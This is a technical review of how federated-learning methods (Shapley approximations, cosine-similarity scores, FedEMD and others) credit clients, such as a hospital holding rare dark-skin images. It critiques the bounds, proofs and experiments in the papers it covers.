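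The correction works because clients with similar data produce similar utilities. When A misses a round, the server can infer much about its contribution from B and C, but no other hospital resembles D. The fitting procedure also minimises squared error, so errors in estimating D's small gains have little effect on the fit. In the original hospital example with 5% dark skin, estimating D's gain of 0.04 as zero adds 0.0016 to the squared error, while doing the same for A's gain of 0.57 when it joins first adds about 0.32, some 200 times as much.

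Fan and colleagues prove that twins receive nearly equal scores if the completed table is accurate enough. Their bound on the gap is $4\delta/N$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $\delta$ is the largest error for any one coalition, summed over the rounds. The division by $N$ appears to be a mistake. A Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, each of which can be wrong by $2\delta$, so each score can also be wrong by $2\delta$ and the proof supports only a bound of $4\delta$ on the gap between two scores. The bound is the same for large and small scores. With $\delta$ = 0.01, a score could be wrong by 0.02, which is half of D's 0.04 but only 7% of A's 0.285. Fan and colleagues did not test a federation with a rare class.

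### Skipping gains that look too small

Testing the rebuilt models is slow even without retraining. With ten clients there are 1,024 coalitions in every round, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, found that these tests took about 98.5% of the time needed to calculate the scores. An earlier shortcut, truncated Monte Carlo, comes from Ghorbani and Zou. It samples random joining orders and stops working through an order once the clients still to join can add very little. GTG-Shapley applies this idea to rebuilt models in four steps:

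1. Test the shared model before and after the round. If its accuracy has changed by no more than a set tolerance, give every client zero for the round.
2. Otherwise, generate joining orders. Clients take turns in the first few places, and the rest of each order is random.
3. Add the clients one at a time, testing the rebuilt model after each. Once accuracy is within a second tolerance of the full round's result, give zero to everyone still to come.
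4. Average over the orders until the scores settle.

Suppose dark skin makes up 1% of the test set and the tolerance in step 3 is 0.01. D's gain is then 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. In the quarter of orders where D joins last, the model is already within 0.008 of its final accuracy, which is inside the tolerance, so D gets zero. D's average score drops from 0.008 to 0.006, while A, B and C lose nothing because each of them adds at least 0.099.

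D loses more credit as the number of majority-data clients grows. If 19 hospitals hold light-skin photographs and any five of them bring the model within 0.002 of its final accuracy on those cases, D gets zero whenever at least five hospitals join before it. That happens in three quarters of the possible joining orders, so D keeps only 0.002. Letting clients take turns going first helps D, since truncation cannot affect the client that joins first.

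D can lose more credit in step 1. If accuracy on dark skin rises by 0.03 a round in the last 20 rounds, after accuracy on light skin has levelled off, each round adds only 0.0003 to overall accuracy. With a tolerance of 0.01, D gets no credit for any of those rounds. A server can avoid both problems by setting the tolerances well below the smallest gain it cares about, but it then has to run more tests.

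Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley with ten clients and MNIST digits, comparing its scores with exact Shapley values from full retraining. When all the clients had the same mix of digits, it was 7.4 times faster than the next fastest method. Its error stayed below 0.01 in four of the five settings. The exception was the setting where each pair of clients specialised in two digits, the case closest to the hospital example. No digit was rare in the test set, which held 892 images of each, so the experiment could not show how truncation affects a small group.

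FedOwen, the method in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, samples coalitions differently. It picks a probability $q$, includes each client with that probability, measures the gains and repeats this for several values of $q$. The theory behind it is that a client in a random order is equally likely to find any fraction of the others already there, so averaging its gain over all $q$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value:

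$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\, v(S_q \cup \{i\}) - v(S_q) \,\big]\, dq$$

where $S_q$ is a random coalition of the other clients. FedOwen also truncates. The paper argues that its estimates stay unbiased because the decision to stop depends only on gains already observed. But the clients it skips receive zero for that order, so truncation lowers the average score of any client that adds a little when it joins late. D is such a client.

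The experiments used five image datasets, with 100 clients and ten selected per round. The training data was long-tailed, so the rarest class had a hundredth or a twentieth as many examples as the most common. Every scoring method had the same number of model tests, and the server used the scores both to choose clients and to weight their updates. FedOwen produced the most accurate model in 28 of 30 configurations. The headline gain of up to 23% is relative, and FedOwen never beat the best rival by more than 1.8 percentage points. The paper reports only overall accuracy, which is a poor guide to accuracy on the rarest classes. It leaves to future work how to make better use of clients that are the only ones with examples of a class.

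### When the test set holds few rare cases

A test set of 1,000 photographs, 5% of which show dark skin, contains only 50 dark-skin cases. If the model's true accuracy on them is 0.8, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50}$, or about 0.06. For the 950 light-skin cases, at a true accuracy of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.01.

An error of 0.06 is small compared with the rise in accuracy on dark skin from 0 to 0.8 that D's data produces over a whole training run, but it matters much more within a single round. A gain of 0.03 on dark skin amounts to one and a half photographs. If D's update also changes the result on 20 light-skin photographs, each equally likely to become right or wrong, the net effect has a standard deviation of about 4.5 photographs, so the random changes on common cases are typically three times as large as D's real gain on rare ones.

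Testing on random batches to save time makes this worse. If 1% of cases are rare, a batch of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time, and in those batches D gets no credit for its work on dark skin. *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a system for forecasting passenger numbers on high-speed railways, keeps all the rare positive cases in every batch. This ensures that every batch contains rare cases, but it cannot help a server that has only a few of them.

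### Different aggregation rules, different scores

The server can combine updates by rules other than weighted averaging, and its choice of rule affects the scores. Geimer, Fiz and State (*On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, 2024) trained federations of three or five clients with eight common rules on four image datasets. They varied how unevenly they split the data among clients and how long each client trained per round, and repeated everything with 70 random seeds, for more than 20,000 training runs. A client's share of the total reward could differ by as much as 50 percentage points between two rules.

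They also compared the scores with each client's share of the data. On the image collection CIFAR-10, with the most uneven split, the largest gap between a client's score and its data share was on average 12.6 points with the ordinary weighted average and 35.8 points with Krum, a rule that discards updates lying far from the others. When the clients held almost equal amounts of data, giving every client the same reward came closer to the data shares than the Shapley scores did under any aggregation rule.

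The clients in these experiments had different amounts of data but the same classes. Rules that ignore outlying updates should be much harder on a client like D. In the example from the first round of training, one parameter went to 1.2 at A, B and C and to 0.2 at D. If the server takes the median, the result is 1.2 with or without D once two other hospitals have joined. If the same holds for every parameter, D adds nothing in the half of the orders where it joins third or last.

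In FedRandom, a later proposal from Geimer and colleagues, the server picks one of five rules at random in each round. It repeats the whole training run 30 times and averages the scores. Geimer and colleagues compared this with averaging the scores from all eight rules, using 324 scenarios. FedRandom's scores varied less in 94% of the scenarios and were closer to the data shares in 85%. But the comparison favoured FedRandom, which used 30 training runs while the baseline used eight, and which left out Krum, the worst rule in the earlier study. The gain in accuracy was sometimes tiny. In one CIFAR-10 setting with clients of almost equal size, the worst-scored client's share was off by 26.7 points instead of 27.5.

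Data share is also a poor reference for judging D's score, because it would make 10% the perfect score whether 5% or 50% of the patients had dark skin. FedRandom can make a score more repeatable, but if every rule undervalues D, the average will too.

### Credit for effects in later rounds

*Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct the assumption that rounds are independent. It splits the value of each training example into two parts. The "drop" is the example's immediate effect on the loss, which the method estimates from how well the example's gradient lines up with the gradient on the test data. The "ripple" is the effect that remains after later rounds have changed the model. To track it, the method multiplies the example's change to the model by $I - \eta H$ for each later round, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is a matrix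 that describes how the training loss curves around the current model.

For a large model $H$ is enormous, so the method keeps only its 20 strongest directions in each round. Any part of an update outside the combined set of these directions gets no ripple credit. This is odd because in a direction where the loss does not curve, multiplying by $I - \eta H$ changes nothing, so the effect should last indefinitely. It could also hurt D, because clients count towards $H$ in proportion to their data. D supplies only a tenth of $H$, so directions that matter only for dark skin may not be among the 20 strongest.

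Scoring during 100 rounds took about twice as long as plain training, and was between 4.6 and 62 times faster than three earlier methods based on the Shapley value. Zeng and colleagues used the scores to weight the clients' updates and measured the accuracy of the resulting model, but did not compare the scores with exact Shapley values. One of their tests had long-tailed data, but they reported only overall accuracy for it.

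Zeng and colleagues also disagree with Fan and colleagues about what a fair score is. Under Ripple Shapley, a client that joins early scores higher than one that joins in the last rounds with identical data, because its updates influence more of the training. Zeng and colleagues compare this to the advantage of entering a market first. The argument is reasonable when clients choose when to join, since early clients commit before anyone knows whether the model will work. It is much weaker when the server picks clients at random, because early clients then score higher by luck.

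## Scoring clients by how closely their updates match the average

All the methods above need a test set, and the mix of cases in it largely determines what hospital D earns. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* lists agreeing on a test set and the heavy computation required as the two main obstacles to using the Shapley value in federated learning. Another family of scores avoids both obstacles by comparing the clients' updates with each other. A client scores well if its update points in the same direction as the average.

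### The cosine gradient Shapley value

*Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a score that later studies still use as a baseline. One can picture an update as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

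The server first scales every update to the same length. If $u_i$ is client $i$'s scaled update, and $u_S$ and $u_N$ are the weighted sums for coalition $S$ and for all the clients, the utility is

$$v(S) = \cos(u_S, u_N)$$

The cosine gradient Shapley value is the ordinary Shapley value with this utility in place of accuracy. An exact calculation would still involve every coalition, so the server uses a shortcut:

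$$\psi_i = \cos(u_i, u_N)$$

After each round, the server blends $\psi_i$ into a running score $r_i$ and rescales the running scores to add up to 1. A client's running score sets the weight of its update in the next round's sum. It also sets the client's reward, which is a share of the new model instead of money. Of the $d$ numbers in the summed update, client $i$ may download only the $q_i$ largest, where

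$$q_i = \left\lfloor d\, \frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)} \right\rfloor$$

and the server replaces the rest with zeros. The highest scorer gets the whole update. A larger $\beta$, which Xu and colleagues call the degree of altruism, narrows the gap, and at infinite $\beta$ everyone gets the same.

A demonstration of the rule used five clients that each held 600 handwritten digits. Three clients had wrong labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their digits, and their cosines averaged 0.19, 0.09 and 0.04. The two clean clients averaged 0.33 and 0.34. The server withheld 83% of the update from the worst client and under 4% from the clean ones.

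In a harder test, ten clients each held data for between one and ten different digits. Their final models averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 64% when clients took turns downloading and 53% when downloads were based on a Shapley value calculated with a test set. Scoring clients against the average took at most 0.4 times as long as training, while the Shapley method took up to 141 times as long as training.

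The gain in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in time. In the same table, clients under plain FedAvg average 53% and the best client reaches 93%. FedAvg gives every client the same model, so these figures cannot be the shared model's accuracy. In *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026) retested the method on CIFAR-10 with uneven classes. The clients' models averaged 37%, compared with 68% for FedAvg's shared model. They say they switched off the reward rule, so withheld downloads do not explain the gap.

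### Why the majority's direction wins

Suppose the model has two parameters, one that matters for light skin and one for dark skin. A, B and C each send the update (1, 0), D sends (0, 1), and the server weights them equally in the first round. The sum is (3, 1). Its cosine with A's update is 0.95 and with D's is 0.32. Scaled to sum to 1, the running scores are 0.3 each for A, B and C and 0.1 for D. The shortcut does not cause D's low score, since D's exact cosine gradient Shapley value is 0.09.

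D's update would improve the model on dark skin without making it worse on light skin, but it scores low only because a single hospital sent it. With three hospitals like D and one like A, the same two updates would swap scores. With $m$ majority-data hospitals, D's share of the total score is $1/(m^2+1)$, which is 10% for three and 1.2% for nine. Under the accuracy-based Shapley value, extra majority-data hospitals would split the credit for light skin among themselves, and D's value would stay at 0.04. In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the matching complaint that redundant clients can earn a large reward for agreeing with the average while adding nothing to the model.

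D's low score then lowers its next one. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the sum points even closer to the light-skin updates, and if the updates keep their directions, D's cosine drops from 0.32 to 0.11. Xu and colleagues smooth the scores by keeping 95% of the old value each round, which slows the decline but doesn't reverse it.

D's reward is also worse than its size suggests. D may download 34% of the update with $\beta = 1$, and 37% with $\beta = 2$, the top of the range Xu and colleagues recommend. Suppose a larger model in which half the parameters matter for light skin and half for dark, with changes of similar size within each half. In the first round's sum, the light-skin changes are three times as large as the dark-skin changes, so D's 34% consists entirely of light-skin changes. Each client's model changes only by what it downloads, so D would get back nothing the model learnt from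 D's own photographs, while A, B and C would get all of it.

If D's update points at 120 degrees to the others, its cosine with the sum is −0.19, and D downloads nothing. D's running score also turns negative, so under the formulas as written the server would subtract D's update in the next round and move the model away from what helps D's patients. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an honest client can get a negative score, which they attribute to noisy training and the irregular shape of the loss. They expect training to succeed anyway if such cases are few.

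### Fair by what standard

Xu and colleagues call an outcome fair if clients that would do well alone end up with better models. They measure fairness as 100 times the correlation between clients' accuracies when they train alone and the accuracies of the models they finally receive. Their method scored above 80 in every experiment in the main paper. But in the supplement, with five clients and $\beta = 2$, it scored 21 and −34 for two of the three ways of splitting the digits.

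The accuracies come from one test set shared by all clients, so it is still the standard for fairness even though the scores do not use it. If dark skin makes up 5% of the test set, A alone would reach an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and D alone would reach 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. A perfectly fair outcome by this definition gives D the worst model. Xu and colleagues state that they assume all clients share one objective, and that they did not study clients who care about performance on their own data, as a hospital does.

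They also prove that, late in training, a client with a higher score and a model sufficiently closer to the server's will have a lower loss. But the proof requires the loss to curve equally in every direction, and a neural network's loss does not. The theorem also uses the average loss over all clients' data, so even under that assumption it does not cover the loss on a client's own patients.

### When rare and common data interfere

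Accuracy-based scores also fall when D's update conflicts with the others. This effect, called interference, happens because a neural network uses the same parameters for many kinds of input. In the hospital example with 5% dark skin, a loss of 0.06 on light skin was enough to make D's Shapley value negative.

Leave-one-out favoured D more than the Shapley value did when there was no interference, but here it favours D less. If D lowers light-skin accuracy by 0.05, its Shapley value is still 0.004, but its leave-one-out score is −0.0075. The Shapley value is higher because D comes first in a quarter of the orders, when there is no light-skin accuracy for it to reduce. A loss of only 4.2 points on light skin brings D's leave-one-out score to zero, cancelling a gain of 80 points on dark skin, because the test set has 19 light-skin photographs for each dark-skin one.

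The server can at least change that ratio. With 20% dark skin, the same 0.05 of interference leaves D with a Shapley value of 0.13. A cosine score has no ratio to adjust, and D scores low even when its update causes no interference.

### Does leaving out the test set help?

Similarity scores take little compute, and the server does not have to find a representative test set or estimate D's gain from 50 photographs.

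If every client takes one small training step, the summed update points in the direction that lowers the clients' weighted average loss fastest. The cosine between a client's update and that sum measures how much the client's step lowers this loss per unit of length. The score therefore behaves like one computed on a test set made of the clients' own training data, where D's photographs count in proportion to D's weight in the average. The objection to a test set with 5% dark skin also applies to this implicit test set, which is harder to inspect.

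This method needs no test set, so clients have none to leak or train on. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that, with accuracy-based scores, a client that knew the whole test set could inflate its own score, and one that knew 1–3% of it could lower a rival's. They also describe ACE, an earlier attack on cosine scores in which a client predicts the next shared model and so earns a high score without training on good data.

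The strongest evidence for similarity scores comes from testing whether they detect useless updates. Pejo and colleagues gave five clients similar data with increasing amounts of label noise, from none to completely random labels. A cosine-based score ranked the clients correctly, from 0.215 for the clean one down to 0.173 for the random one, while GTG-Shapley's scores followed no clear pattern. If the server paid clients in proportion to their cosine-based scores, though, the random client would still earn 80% as much as the clean one. And when the server combined updates with Krum, the random client scored higher than the clean one.

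Cosine scoring handles noisy labels more easily than rare data. Xu and colleagues argue that a client sending random numbers would score close to zero, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to any other. But D's update in the two-parameter example is also at right angles to the others. A free-rider in D's place whose random numbers gave an update at right angles to the others would score the same 0.32, so the score can't be used to distinguish a hospital with new information from one with none.

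Clients with more data also score higher when the server weights the average by amount of data. In another experiment by Pejo and colleagues, a client with 51.1% of the examples scored 0.556 and one with 6.1% scored 0.054, while the GTG-Shapley scores all lay between 0.19 and 0.22. Scaling the updates to equal length, as Xu and colleagues do, removes this advantage at the start of training.

The privacy case for this method is weaker than it looks, because the server must see each client's update to compute its cosine. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* that secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates, rules this out. Each client could compute its own cosine, but it would then be reporting its own score. The paper adds that the average is a poor reference point because it may include bad updates.

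### Newer similarity scores

*Cost-TrustFL* (2025) changes the comparison by multiplying the cosine by the length of the update and setting negative cosines to zero. If D's update is at right angles to the others and twice as long, D scores 1.11 against 0.83 for A and ranks first. However, any client could raise its score by sending a longer update, and D still scores zero if its update opposes the average.

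*Blockchain-based Framework for Scalable and Incentivized Federated Learning* (2025) weights alignment by the number of examples and penalises clients whose alignment stays negative. Both rules would count against D. The paper warns that specialised contributors with unique data may be under-rewarded in conventional systems, and proposes periodic checks to adjust for this.

Other methods compare clients class by class. ShapFed, which Ukaye and colleagues retested, takes the cosine separately for each class in the network's last layer and averages the results. A client that alone holds a class dominates the average for that class, so its update should match that average. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contribution Evaluation of Heterogeneous Participants in Federated Learning via Prototypical Representations* that very different parameters can give equally good models, so they compare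 the clients' average internal representation of each class instead. Neither approach would help D much, because its photographs show the same kinds of lesion as everyone else's, but on skin that is rare among the clients' photographs.

Ukaye and colleagues replace similarity with entropy, a measure of how evenly the last layer's update is spread across classes. They suggest that entropy can credit clients with minority labels, but they did not measure this. In their demonstration, among clients with equal amounts of data, those with fewer kinds of digit scored lower, so a client with only one rare class would probably score lowest. They did show that the cosine gradient Shapley value is unreliable even by Xu and colleagues' standard. Its correlation with the clients' accuracy when training alone was 0.88 on CIFAR-10 with uneven classes, 0.12 on handwritten characters and −0.07 on one split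 of CIFAR-100.

Cheng and colleagues report separately on clients with unusual data, which they call Heroes. They tested how often each score ranks a Hero above another honest client, where 0.5 is chance. Plain cosine similarity reached 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on a text dataset, while their own method reached 0.99 and 0.97. The cosine results need some caution because the table gives identical figures, to three decimal places, for CIFAR-10 and for handwritten characters, including the 0.61.

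The exact Shapley value scored a perfect 1.0 on CIFAR-10, so every Hero there was a client that accuracy-based scoring already ranked above the other honest clients. D is not such a client, since it ranks last at 5% dark skin. The method could also take away the credit D does have. It groups clients with similar updates, gives each group a Shapley value, and gives no credit to members whose updates oppose the gradient on the test data. If D is alone in its group and its update is at 120 degrees to the majority's, the server would share D's credit among the other groups.

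## The Maverick study: clients that alone hold a rare class

Later work on clients with unusual data often starts from a study at Delft University of Technology. In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argued that the Shapley value underestimates Mavericks, their name for clients that are the only source of some kind of data. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2023) published a revised version, *Maverick Matters*. Their example is a children's hospital that has most of the data on paediatric heart disease. Without that hospital, the other clients cannot train a model that diagnoses these children well.

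An exclusive Maverick is a client that alone holds one or more classes, while shared Mavericks are a small group of clients that together hold a class. In the 2021 version, nearly all of a Maverick's data belong to its own class. In the 2023 version, it also holds the same share of every other class as the other clients do. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the same split.

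Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, has 6,000 training images in each of ten classes. Suppose 50 clients share them under the 2023 definition and one client is the Maverick for trousers. It holds all 6,000 trouser images and 120 images from each of the other nine classes, or 7,080 in total. Every other client holds 1,080.

Trousers are as common in this federation as shirts or shoes, and the Maverick is its largest client. Hospital D, by contrast, is the smallest client in its federation, and photographs like its own are scarce there. Huang and colleagues limit their theoretical claims to Mavericks with at least the average amount of data, so the claims do not cover D, which has 100 photographs when the average is 250.

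### Fairness as payment by volume

To call a score too low, one needs a standard for what it should be. Huang and colleagues compare a client's share of the total score with its share of the data. If client $k$ holds a fraction $q_k$ of the data used in a round and receives a fraction $c_k$ of the total score, the fairness of its treatment is

$$U_k = 1 - |q_k - c_k|$$

and the fairness of the system is the average of $U_k$ over clients and rounds. A system is perfectly fair, with a value of 1, if every client's score share equals its data share.

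When the server picks the trouser Maverick and four ordinary clients, the Maverick has 62% of the round's data and each of the others has 9.5%. Perfect fairness would give the Maverick 62% of the score. If all five scored the same, the Maverick's fairness would be 0.58 and the system's would be 0.83. In the experiments, the system's fairness rose from slightly below 0.8 to nearly 0.85, close to what equal scores would produce.

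Judging fairness by data volume assumes that volume is the right measure of contribution, which is the point in dispute. If volume were the right measure, the server could count examples and would not need the Shapley value. Oddly, this standard also rates D's treatment in the hospital example as fairer when the test set has few photographs of dark skin. D's fairness is 0.945 when dark skin makes up 5% of the test set and 0.63 when it makes up 50%, because D's share of the score is closer to its 10% share of the photographs in the first case.

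Huang and colleagues also compare a Maverick's score with the average score of the clients in the round, which does not depend on volume. Their main claim is that a Maverick's score starts below that average and later rises to it, but not above it.

### Does the theory predict a low score?

The argument starts from the influence index, a form of leave-one-out. If $L(w)$ is the loss of the model after the round and $L(w_{-k})$ is the loss of the model that leaves out client $k$'s update, the index is

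$$\mathrm{Inf}_k = L(w) - L(w_{-k})$$

Lower loss is better, so a useful client has a negative index, and a more useful client has a lower one. For example, if the loss is 0.5 with the client and 0.8 without it, the index is −0.3. The argument goes wrong because Huang and colleagues read a low index as a low contribution.

Huang and colleagues first consider a client with at least half the round's data. In place of the model that the other clients would have made, they use $n_k(w - w_k)$, where $n_k$ is the client's number of examples and $w_k$ is its model. The correct expression is $(w - q_k w_k)/(1 - q_k)$. Suppose the client has exactly half the data, and a parameter is 1.0 in the shared model and 0.8 in the client's. The other clients' average is then 1.2, but with 7,080 examples their expression gives 1,416. Huang and colleagues expect this model to do as badly as a random one. They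 are probably right, but the model has little to do with the one the others would have made. From its high loss they conclude that the large client has a low index and is treated unfairly. By their own definition, a low index means that removing the client does great damage.

The Maverick study next argues that removing a client with unusual data pushes the model's class distribution further from the federation's than removing an ordinary client would, and so leads to a higher loss. The derivation in the 2021 supplement treats $\sum p \log p$ as the entropy of a distribution, when it is the negative of the entropy, and the step does not follow once the sign is corrected. If all classes are equally common in the federation, the derived inequality cannot hold, because both sides equal the logarithm of the number of classes. The conclusion is still believable, since a model trained without the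 Maverick cannot recognise trousers. But a higher loss without the Maverick is a reason to expect its leave-one-out score to be high.

To extend the result to the Shapley value, Huang and colleagues break the difference between a Maverick's value and an ordinary client's into three terms and argue that all three are negative. One term is the loss of the Maverick's model alone minus the loss of the ordinary client's model alone. They say this term is negative because a client with only one class has a higher loss, but a higher loss makes the term positive.

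A simpler formula shows what the outcome depends on. If the server picks $K$ clients, the Shapley values of the Maverick $m$ and an ordinary client $n$ differ by

$$\phi_m - \phi_n = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{s=0}^{K-2} \operatorname*{avg}_{|S|=s} \big[\, v(S \cup \{m\}) - v(S \cup \{n\}) \,\big]$$

where $S$ ranges over the coalitions of $s$ other clients. With five clients, this averages the effect of swapping an ordinary client for the Maverick in a group with zero, one, two or three others. Alone, the Maverick does worse, because it has seen little except trousers. Alongside three others it may do better, because only its group can recognise all ten classes. Which effect is larger depends on the data and on the stage of training, and the argument does not settle it.

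The theory also doesn't explain why the score should later rise to the average. Huang and colleagues assume that late in training, the class distribution is the same whichever client the server leaves out. But their argument about size predicts that a large client's index stays below the others' as training continues.

### What the experiments found

The claim that Mavericks score low therefore rests on the experiments. In each round, the server picked five of 50 clients at random, and each trained for one pass over its data. With one exclusive Maverick, on both Fashion-MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs, the Maverick's Shapley value rose over time but stayed below the average of the five picked clients until about round 160. Accuracy nevertheless went up when the server picked the Maverick. The server scored a Maverick only in the rounds when it was picked, about one in ten, so a run of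 200 rounds yields only around 20 scores.

These test sets have about the same number of images in each class, so trousers are not under-represented. If the classes did not interfere with each other, the Maverick under the 2023 definition would score well above average. It would get all the credit for trousers, which are a tenth of the test set, and a fifth of the credit for the other nine classes, for a total of 10% + 18% = 28%, against 18% for each of the others. Under the 2021 definition, where the Maverick has only trousers, it would get 10% and the others 22.5% each, so it would score below average even without interference.

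Interference probably explains the low score where the Maverick holds other classes too. In a coalition of the Maverick and one ordinary client, 74% of the images are trousers, and FedAvg gives the Maverick's update more weight because it holds more images. The rebuilt model will tend to misclassify other items as trousers, and the damage to the other nine classes lowers the Maverick's score. The same effect can turn D's score negative, but for the Maverick, changing the mix of the test set would not remove it.

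The 2021 version also reports runs with two or three Mavericks, exclusive or shared. Their scores were close to the average, and the early phase of low scores had almost disappeared, so the finding that a Maverick scores below average applies only to a lone one. Huang and colleagues still call the scores unfair because each Maverick holds more data than an ordinary client. That judgement depends entirely on the view that rewards should be proportional to data volume.

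The study also tested a server that knows which client is the Maverick and picks it every round. At first the model learned faster than under random selection and almost matched one trained on IID data, but later it fell behind. With the Maverick always present, more than half the images in every round were trousers, and the model drifted towards that class. Because data that helped early can hurt later, a low score for the Maverick in a late round can be accurate for that round.

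In its closing statement, the Maverick study says it has shown that federated learning discriminates against clients with unusual data, and that this bias is likely to exclude people from minority groups. Its experiments used digits, clothes and photographs of animals and vehicles, and no class was scarce, so the claim about minority groups is an argument by analogy.

### Choosing clients by their class counts

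Huang and colleagues' remedy, FedEMD, leaves contribution scores aside and chooses clients by their data. Before training, each client reports how many examples of each class it holds. The server measures how far each client's mix is from a reference mix using the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one has to move, times the distance moved, to turn one distribution into another. The chance of picking client $i$ in round $t$ comes from

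$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tilde d^{\,g}_i - t\,\beta\,\tilde d^{\,c}_i\big)$$

where $\tilde d^{\,g}_i$ is its distance from the federation's overall mix, $\tilde d^{\,c}_i$ is its distance from the mix of all the clients picked so far, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Early on, $t$ is small and unusual clients have the advantage. As $t$ grows, the second term takes over and the server picks them less often.

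The constant $\beta$ needs careful tuning. For Fashion-MNIST, values between 0.008 and 0.01 worked, while at 0.1 the server picked the Maverick too rarely. Huang and colleagues found that FedEMD does best when the Maverick's average chance of selection over the whole run is close to that of any other client. A well-tuned FedEMD therefore picks the Maverick about as often as random selection would, but earlier.

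The Maverick study compared FedEMD with five alternatives, including one that picks clients with probabilities based on their Shapley values. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over three runs, of the number of rounds each method needed to reach 99% of the accuracy that random selection achieves. The server either averaged updates equally or weighted them by each client's amount of data.

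| Dataset | Averaging | Random | Shapley-based | FedEMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | equal | 133 ± 44 | 147 ± 53 | 99 ± 25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | equal | 144 ± 51 | 103 ± 56 | 131 ± 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | equal | 141 ± 6 | 184 ± 9 | 140 ± 15 |
| STL-10 | equal | 122 ± 50 | 190 ± 3 | 96 ± 5 |
| MNIST | by data | 72 ± 29 | 49 ± 3 | 40 ± 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | by data | 111 ± 38 | 80 ± 40 | 80 ± 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | by data | 143 ± 26 | 132 ± 27 | 107 ± 11 |
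| STL-10 | by data | 180 ± 1 | 181 ± 11 | 95 ± 3 |

The clearest gain is on STL-10, which has only 500 training images per class. On the other datasets, the differences are often smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence that undervaluing a Maverick slows training is mixed. Shapley-based selection should be slow if it neglects the Maverick, and with equal averaging it was slower than random selection on three of the four datasets. When averaging was weighted by data, however, it was faster than random selection on three datasets and level on the fourth.

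The text of the 2023 paper does not match these figures. It describes FedEMD as faster than Shapley-based selection on Fashion-MNIST, but gives 104 rounds for FedEMD and 72 for Shapley-based selection. The advertised saving of 26.9% matches the average saving over FedProx when the server weights by data. FedProx is a method that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model. The average saving over the best competing method on each dataset is about 17%.

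FedEMD would not help hospital D, because it compares clients by class. Unless the hospitals also reported skin colour, D would look like a small but ordinary client.

### Data from real hospitals

In *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*, Jiang, Roth and colleagues (2023) used images from different medical centres, so the differences between clients were real. One task was to outline the optic disc and cup in retinal photographs from six sources, and the other was to outline the prostate in MRI scans from six institutions. They retrained the model without each client in turn and measured the fall in the Dice score, which rates from 0 to 100 how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one.

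| Client | Share of training images | Share of leave-one-out contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, client 5 | 8.8% | 44% |
| Retina, client 6 | 44.2% | 5.5% |
| Prostate, client 5 | 16.6% | 68.5% |
| Prostate, client 6 | 34.8% | 4.7% |

In both federations, the client with the most images contributed about 5%. On the retina task, the client whose data differed most from the others' scored highest, whereas a Maverick starts below average. Leave-one-out should score a client highly when no other client can replace it.

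The averaging method probably helped retina client 5. In their main results, Jiang and colleagues average the Dice score over the six clients, so each client's patients get a sixth of the weight. If they did the same here, client 5 had 16.7% of the weight with 8.8% of the images. Removing it lowered the optic disc score by 6.9 points. With equal weighting, if all of that loss fell on client 5's own patients, their score dropped by about 41 points.

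Client 5 had a high contribution score, but the shared model served it poorly. FedAvg's model scored 40.8 on client 5's images, while a model that client 5 trained alone scored 79.8. Jiang and colleagues' method, FedCE, gives a client more weight if its update points away from the others' and if the others' combined model makes many errors on its data. FedCE raised the shared model's score to 57.3, still far below 79.8. If the shared model were the only reward, the most valuable client would have had a good reason to leave.

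Scores based on agreement with the average matched the leave-one-out results poorly. On the retina task, leave-one-out had a correlation of −0.45 with the weights from the cosine gradient Shapley value and −0.40 with clients' shares of the data. On the prostate task, both correlations were close to zero. With six clients, the negative correlations could easily be chance, but neither measure identified the client that mattered most. FedCE's own scores had correlations above 0.9 on both tasks, which is less surprising, since it rewards clients for being different.

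The Nottingham centre's negative Shapley value in Ghorbani and Zou's cancer experiment suggests that having unusual patients does not guarantee a centre a high score. The choice between leave-one-out and the Shapley value may also matter more for Mavericks than Huang and colleagues assume when they treat the two as following the same trend.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues split three collections of medical images unevenly among nine simulated clients and compared leave-one-out with exact Shapley values from full retraining. The rank correlation was 0.74 for skin lesions, 0.52 for brain scans and 0.75 for tissue samples. Cosine scores did much worse, with average rank correlations of 0.00, 0.08 and 0.21, in the same order, against a round-by-round estimate of the Shapley value. The test sets had equal numbers of each class, so a rare diagnosis counted as much as a common one. However, the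 results cover whole rankings and do not separate out the clients that held rare diagnoses.

Cheng and colleagues did separate out clients with unusual data, which they called Heroes. They divided 224,316 chest X-rays by patient among 100 simulated hospitals, some of which were Heroes. GTG-Shapley ranked a Hero above another honest client about 80% of the time, and their own method did so 99% of the time. The paper reports the two methods' results as 0.821 and 0.848 on chest X-rays and their accuracy as 82.1% and 84.8% on CIFAR-10. These results need checking because the digits are the same for both datasets.

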